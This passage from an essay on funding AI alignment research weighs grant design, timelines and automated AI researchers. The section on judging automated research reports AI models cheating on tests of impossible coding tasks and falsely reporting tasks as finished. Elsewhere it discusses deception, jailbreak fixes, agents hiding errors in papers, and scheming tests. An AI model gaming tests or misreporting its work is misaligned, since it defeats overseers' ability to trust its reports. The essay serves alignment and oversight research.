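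Smaller programmes select in less obvious ways. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. It invites work on some difficult questions, such as what causes emergent misalignment, and says that negative results can be useful. But credits don't help someone who needs a salary to work on a proof. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) offers money, computing power and office space, and gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Each condition is sensible, but it may exclude someone with a good idea for reasons unrelated to the idea.

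Some funders say they will accept failure. *Our grantmaking process*, a small fund's policy statement, compares its approach to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits its technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. These are statements of intent, as was the ERC's. A better sign of whether a funder accepts failure is how it treats people who reapply after a failed project.

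### Stopping projects and reporting what happened

A funder that backs risky projects has to stop some of them without punishing the people involved. Small grants avoid this problem because they run out, but large ones need conditions. The conditions on Resolution's grant, for example, concern hiring and computing power, neither of which shows whether its ideas work.

ARIA labels each project in Safeguarded AI as active or closed. Among its mathematical projects, Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning theory for AI safety is closed, and an Oxford project on certifying AI agents is active. Many funders publish less than this, but "closed" could mean that a project succeeded, failed, ended on schedule or no longer suited the programme, and another funder considering similar work would need to know which.

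Alignment funders could copy the ERC's practice of regularly having experts assess a random sample of finished projects, which prevents it from reporting only its favourites. The ERC also gave Veugelers and her colleagues the data on rejected applicants that they needed to find the penalty for novelty. The Alignment Project has roughly 700 applications that its reviewers did not find very promising, and in a few years it could ask those applicants what became of their ideas. Some of them would have done the work with other money, and a sample of 100 might be enough to show whether the reviewers had missed many good projects.

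### Long grants from funders tied to AI companies

Funders can keep a promise to tolerate early failure only if they don't run out of money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. This matters because much of the field's money comes from people with large stakes in AI. Chen lists employees of the AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, and suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that the next wave of money depended on AI companies going public, which Anthropic has since done.

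One person who answered Chen cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything. Even a 10% chance every two years would come to about 23% over a five-year grant. Another reply suggested that a crash might not matter, because it would probably slow AI progress and so make money for safety less urgent. That may be true for the field as a whole, but a researcher who leaves a secure job for a five-year project still needs to be paid in the fourth year. Funders could deal with this by setting the whole sum aside at the start, although they would then have less to spend on other projects.

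### Few funders and few reviewers

Most of the evidence above comes from medicine and European science, where a rejected scientist can often try another agency. Alignment researchers have fewer funders to try. If each funder has a 20% chance of recognising a good but strange idea, the chance that at least one of five independent funders recognises it is 67%. If all five ask the same adviser, that chance could be close to 20%.

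Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide, and expects them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon, or about $17–33 million each. By comparison, Boudreau and colleagues used 142 reviewers for one competition at one medical school. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says that the field has too few grantmakers. Hiring more would help most if they came from different backgrounds and could approve some grants without everyone's agreement. If they all trained under the same few people, the field would process applications faster but probably reject the same ideas.

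HHMI's success may also be hard to copy because it gave freedom to scientists who had already done excellent work, in a field where experts broadly agree on what excellent work is. Alignment is young, and many of the people with unusual ideas have no such record. The study provides little evidence about what would happen if a funder gave a newcomer five years of support and asked for nothing in return. A funder could start with a year's support and offer a much longer grant to those who used it well, whether or not they got positive results.

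The reward for late success is the hardest part of Manso's theory to apply. If nobody can tell whether a method will work on much more capable AI, the reward may go to whoever argues best, or to whoever has the best results on current models, which brings back the pressure toward proven methods. But funders can often recognise a convincing failure. Suppose a grant guaranteed two more years of support, on any topic, to a researcher who showed clearly why their own idea could not work. An idle researcher could not easily claim this support, because explaining why an idea fails takes work. Researchers would no longer have to defend a bad idea to keep a salary, and anyone who later had the same idea would know why it failed.

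## What a short deadline and automated research change

Tolerating early failure makes sense only if researchers have time to use what they learn from it. How much they should explore therefore depends on how many more attempts they can make before very capable AI arrives. AI that does research could increase that number.

### Three tries or four

In a small bandit problem, a research group has one method that succeeds 60% of the time and a new one it knows nothing about, so it treats every success rate from zero to 100% as equally likely for the new method. The group therefore expects the new method to succeed half the time, which looks worse, but each try improves that estimate. After s successes in n tries, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A success on the first try raises it to two-thirds, and a failure lowers it to one-third. Two successes in a row raise it to three-quarters.

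With three tries left, always using the known method gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 expected successes. If the group tries the new method first, that try adds 0.5 expected successes. If it fails, which happens half the time, the group returns to the known method for the last two tries, which add 1.2. If the first try succeeds, the group should use the new method again. After a second success, a third try with the new method adds 0.75. If the second try fails, the new method's estimated success rate drops to 0.5, so the group returns to the known method, which adds 0.6.

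Value of the last two tries after a first success: 2/3 + (2/3 × 0.75) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367

Total: 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.2) + (1/2 × 1.367) = 1.783

The known method wins narrowly. With four tries left, it gives 2.4. If the group tries the new method first and it fails, the other three tries are worth 1.8. If it succeeds, they are worth more, because the second try is again worth two-thirds and the last two are together worth 1.5 if the second try succeeds and 1.2 if it fails.

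Value of the last three tries after a first success: 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 2.067

Total: 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.8) + (1/2 × 2.067) = 2.433

Now the new method should go first. The differences are small, but one extra try is enough to reverse the answer.

The answer also changes if only the quality of the group's final method matters, not the successes along the way. The group learns nothing from using the known method again. One try of the new method succeeds half the time, which raises its estimated success rate to two-thirds. If the try fails, the group goes back to the known method, which succeeds 60% of the time. The final method's expected success rate is 63.3% after one try and 65% after two. In this version, the group should test the new method even if it has only one try left.

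Alignment is mostly like this second version, for the reasons given earlier. But the example assumes that each try finishes before the deadline and that the group can tell whether it worked. A theory that needs ten years of development can't be tried even once in three years.

### How much time is left

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years. He said it could take 10 or 20, and he hopes it does. He thinks people overestimate the chance that AI will stay good only at tasks with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

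Two forecasters whom Patel interviewed later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), disagreed more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not that rapid, self-reinforcing progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He doubts that AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without more computing power and data.

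A short deadline seems to favour proven methods, because they are ready to use. It also leaves little time for people to notice a good new idea. The highly novel papers that Wang and colleagues studied took until their fourth year to pull ahead of ordinary ones, which would be too late if Irving's forecast is right.

Yet Irving co-founded Resolution, which is betting heavily on theory. He doubts that methods tested on models below human level will keep working above it, and he hopes that AI can do much of the theoretical work in the time available. So two people who agree on the deadline can still disagree about how to divide research effort if one of them expects proven methods to fail.

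### Planning for a date nobody knows

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A five-year project that would be useless once such AI arrives therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, so it is still a better choice than a quick project if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time.

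A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. At that probability, the slow project has to be more than twice as valuable as the quick one to be the better choice. This is a higher requirement, but a promising theory could still meet it.

Ord adds that the longer AI takes to arrive, the less it will resemble today's systems, so he would put less into approaches that depend on the details of those systems. Nine years earlier, transformers, the network design behind today's language models, did not exist. But RLHF remained useful after that change. The commenter thought most people should still plan for early AI, partly because work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early.

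Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to calculate the balance. "Early" AI meant AI within twenty years, and "late" AI meant AI in the five decades after that. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore adds a tenth as much to a total of 1,000 years as to a total of 100. The value of extra work for early AI, relative to late AI, is then the product of three ratios:

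(chance of early AI / chance of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to early AI / its relevance to late AI) × (total work by the deadline if AI is late / total if it is early)

Multiplying the median guesses of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By their estimates, extra work for early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work for later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

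A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so a 1% boost now leaves the field 1% bigger whenever the deadline comes. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was three times as much for late AI as for early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and favours late AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that switching from one person's guesses to another's could reverse the result.

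The first model can be updated with Erdil's forecast, which gives the early case, before 2029, a 20% chance. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, work for the early case is the better choice as long as the late case will get more than four times as much work in total. A field growing by 21% a year, the earlier estimate for technical staff, would easily do that much by 2040. So even a fairly long forecast can justify a lot of work for early AI. This favours methods suited to current systems, because Cotton-Barratt thought a short deadline could justify assuming a particular kind of AI and solving the problem only for that kind.

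In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave reasons to wait. Research done too early may address the wrong problem or repeat what later tools could do more easily. He thought it plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that building up the field was a better use of the early years. But he also thought that research with many steps that have to happen in order might need to start early. This helps the case for theory, since adding people or AI agents to a long chain of steps does not shorten it much.

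Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives different advice to researchers and funders who want to prevent an AI takeover. An experienced researcher who can start immediately probably does the most good by preparing for AI that arrives early in the period two to ten years from now. A funder does more by preparing for AI that arrives later in that period, because new organisations take time to use large sums well and because funders may one day be able to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. The comparison doesn't account for how likely each arrival date is. It suggests that funders should be the main source of support for research that takes a long time to produce results, and that researchers who already know a working method should be slower to leave it.

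### What AI researchers have done so far

Automation can allow more attempts before the same deadline. If each attempt takes a year, there is time for three in three years. If AI cuts each attempt to nine months, there is time for four in the same three years, which was enough to change the answer in the example.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Each method's score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

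According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a workspace, a shared forum, access to a server that scored results, and a deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers had scored 0.23 after spending seven days refining four of the best existing methods. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days.

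The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time. That total is less than the smallest grant the Alignment Project typically makes. At that price, a funder can afford to test ideas that look unlikely to work, as long as a computer can score the results.

The models in the experiment were small, with about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and according to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production". Automated search can find whatever raises a score in one setting, but somebody still has to test the result in a realistic setting, and automation has done less to reduce that work.

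A second experiment did better on this point. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults one at a time, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and found fixes for all of them. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the fixes did not make the models less capable. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours.

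This is good evidence that AI can improve proven methods, and it weakens the case for assigning another person to that work. People had already named and measured all ten faults, and the agents had a score to raise, but nobody has a score for whether a model would seize power if it could. As agents take over the measurable work, an extra person will often add more by finding faults that nobody has measured or by developing ideas that nobody knows how to score.

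### When judging becomes the bottleneck

Leike's plan for an AI that helps with alignment depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Suppose agents produce 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are good, and a reviewer accepts all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer then accepts 100 good proposals and 495 bad ones, so only 17% of those accepted are good. Doubling the number of proposals would double the reviewer's work without improving that share.

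Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in research done by AI will be harder to catch than those in human research, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Their main reason is that developers train AI on human approval. When people can't reliably judge a task, this training removes only the mistakes they notice. Irving describes a similar effect in the board game Go. A program that trains only against a weak, unchanging opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but then loses badly to a strong one. A human reviewer whose judgement doesn't improve is in the position of the weak opponent.

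AI can also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may also have too many papers to read carefully, and some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Models in early 2026 already made cruder errors. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

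Correct results can mislead too, if people combine them badly. Suppose people give a new model a 50% chance of scheming before seeing any evidence, and ten papers, none with a mistake of its own, then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

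Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, which is hard to confirm because people can't judge the harder work. The other is scalable oversight, but methods such as debate have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on one another.

Bowkis and colleagues think people choose badly between research directions, so a funder can't safely leave the split between proven and novel work to AI just because AI has become good at running experiments. Overall, their argument is a reason to move some people into work on how to check automated research. They suggest tests that could start now, such as having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

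### Two filters against false progress

Resolution thinks theory can ease the problem of judging. In its launch post, it claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. A computer can check a formal proof however strange the reasoning that led to it, so AI can practise mathematics without relying on human approval. Resolution cites AI's disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a sign that this is becoming practical.

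Resolution proposes using theory and experiment as two separate filters. In the example above, a second filter that also passed 5% of bad proposals would cut the 495 bad ones to about 25. If it kept all 100 good ones, about 80% of the remaining proposals would be good. This only works if the filters make different mistakes. If a proof and an experiment both rest on the same wrong definition of honesty, the second filter won't remove the bad proposals that passed the first.

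A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI. Resolution acknowledges this, saying that it expects its theories to be highly simplified and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Irving uses an example from debate research to show why it helps to have both filters. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people argued over physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The team fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say that something seemed wrong, but not where. Experiments revealed this problem, whereas theorists working alone might have assumed that an honest debater can always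 find the flaw. The problem is now easy to describe mathematically, but nobody has a good solution.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, both in Resolution's founding team, make the case for automated theory, and they also helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues that warns about automated alignment. They are trying to solve the problem they described, and Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time. Successful automation could fit years of mathematics into a short period, which would be a stronger reason to favour theory than any earlier argument about deadlines. But if automation fails, a field that had moved heavily into theory would have fewer working methods to fall back on.

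### Many copies of one researcher

Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one AI model to produce more similar work than human researchers do, because the copies share the same weights and training, while people have different teachers, hunches and blind spots. This similarity would weaken the strongest reason to expect AI to help with exploration. In AE Studio's model of a hundred approaches, the chance that at least one was crucial would fall from 63% to about 10% if the approaches amounted to only ten different ideas.

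Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. Hao and colleagues found a narrowing that is consistent with their argument, but it mostly concerned older tools. Neither paper shows whether today's agents have less varied ideas about alignment than people do.

Funders could test fairly cheaply whether AI agents' ideas are more alike than human researchers' ideas. They could give the same open question to fifty researchers and fifty agents, remove the names, and ask outside experts to count the different ideas in each set. If the agents' ideas were much more alike, people with unusual views would become more valuable as AI took over other work, because they could give the agents starting points to develop. Using models from several companies might also help. Resolution already plans to have models check their work against a model from another family, which should catch some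 errors that copies of the same model would share.
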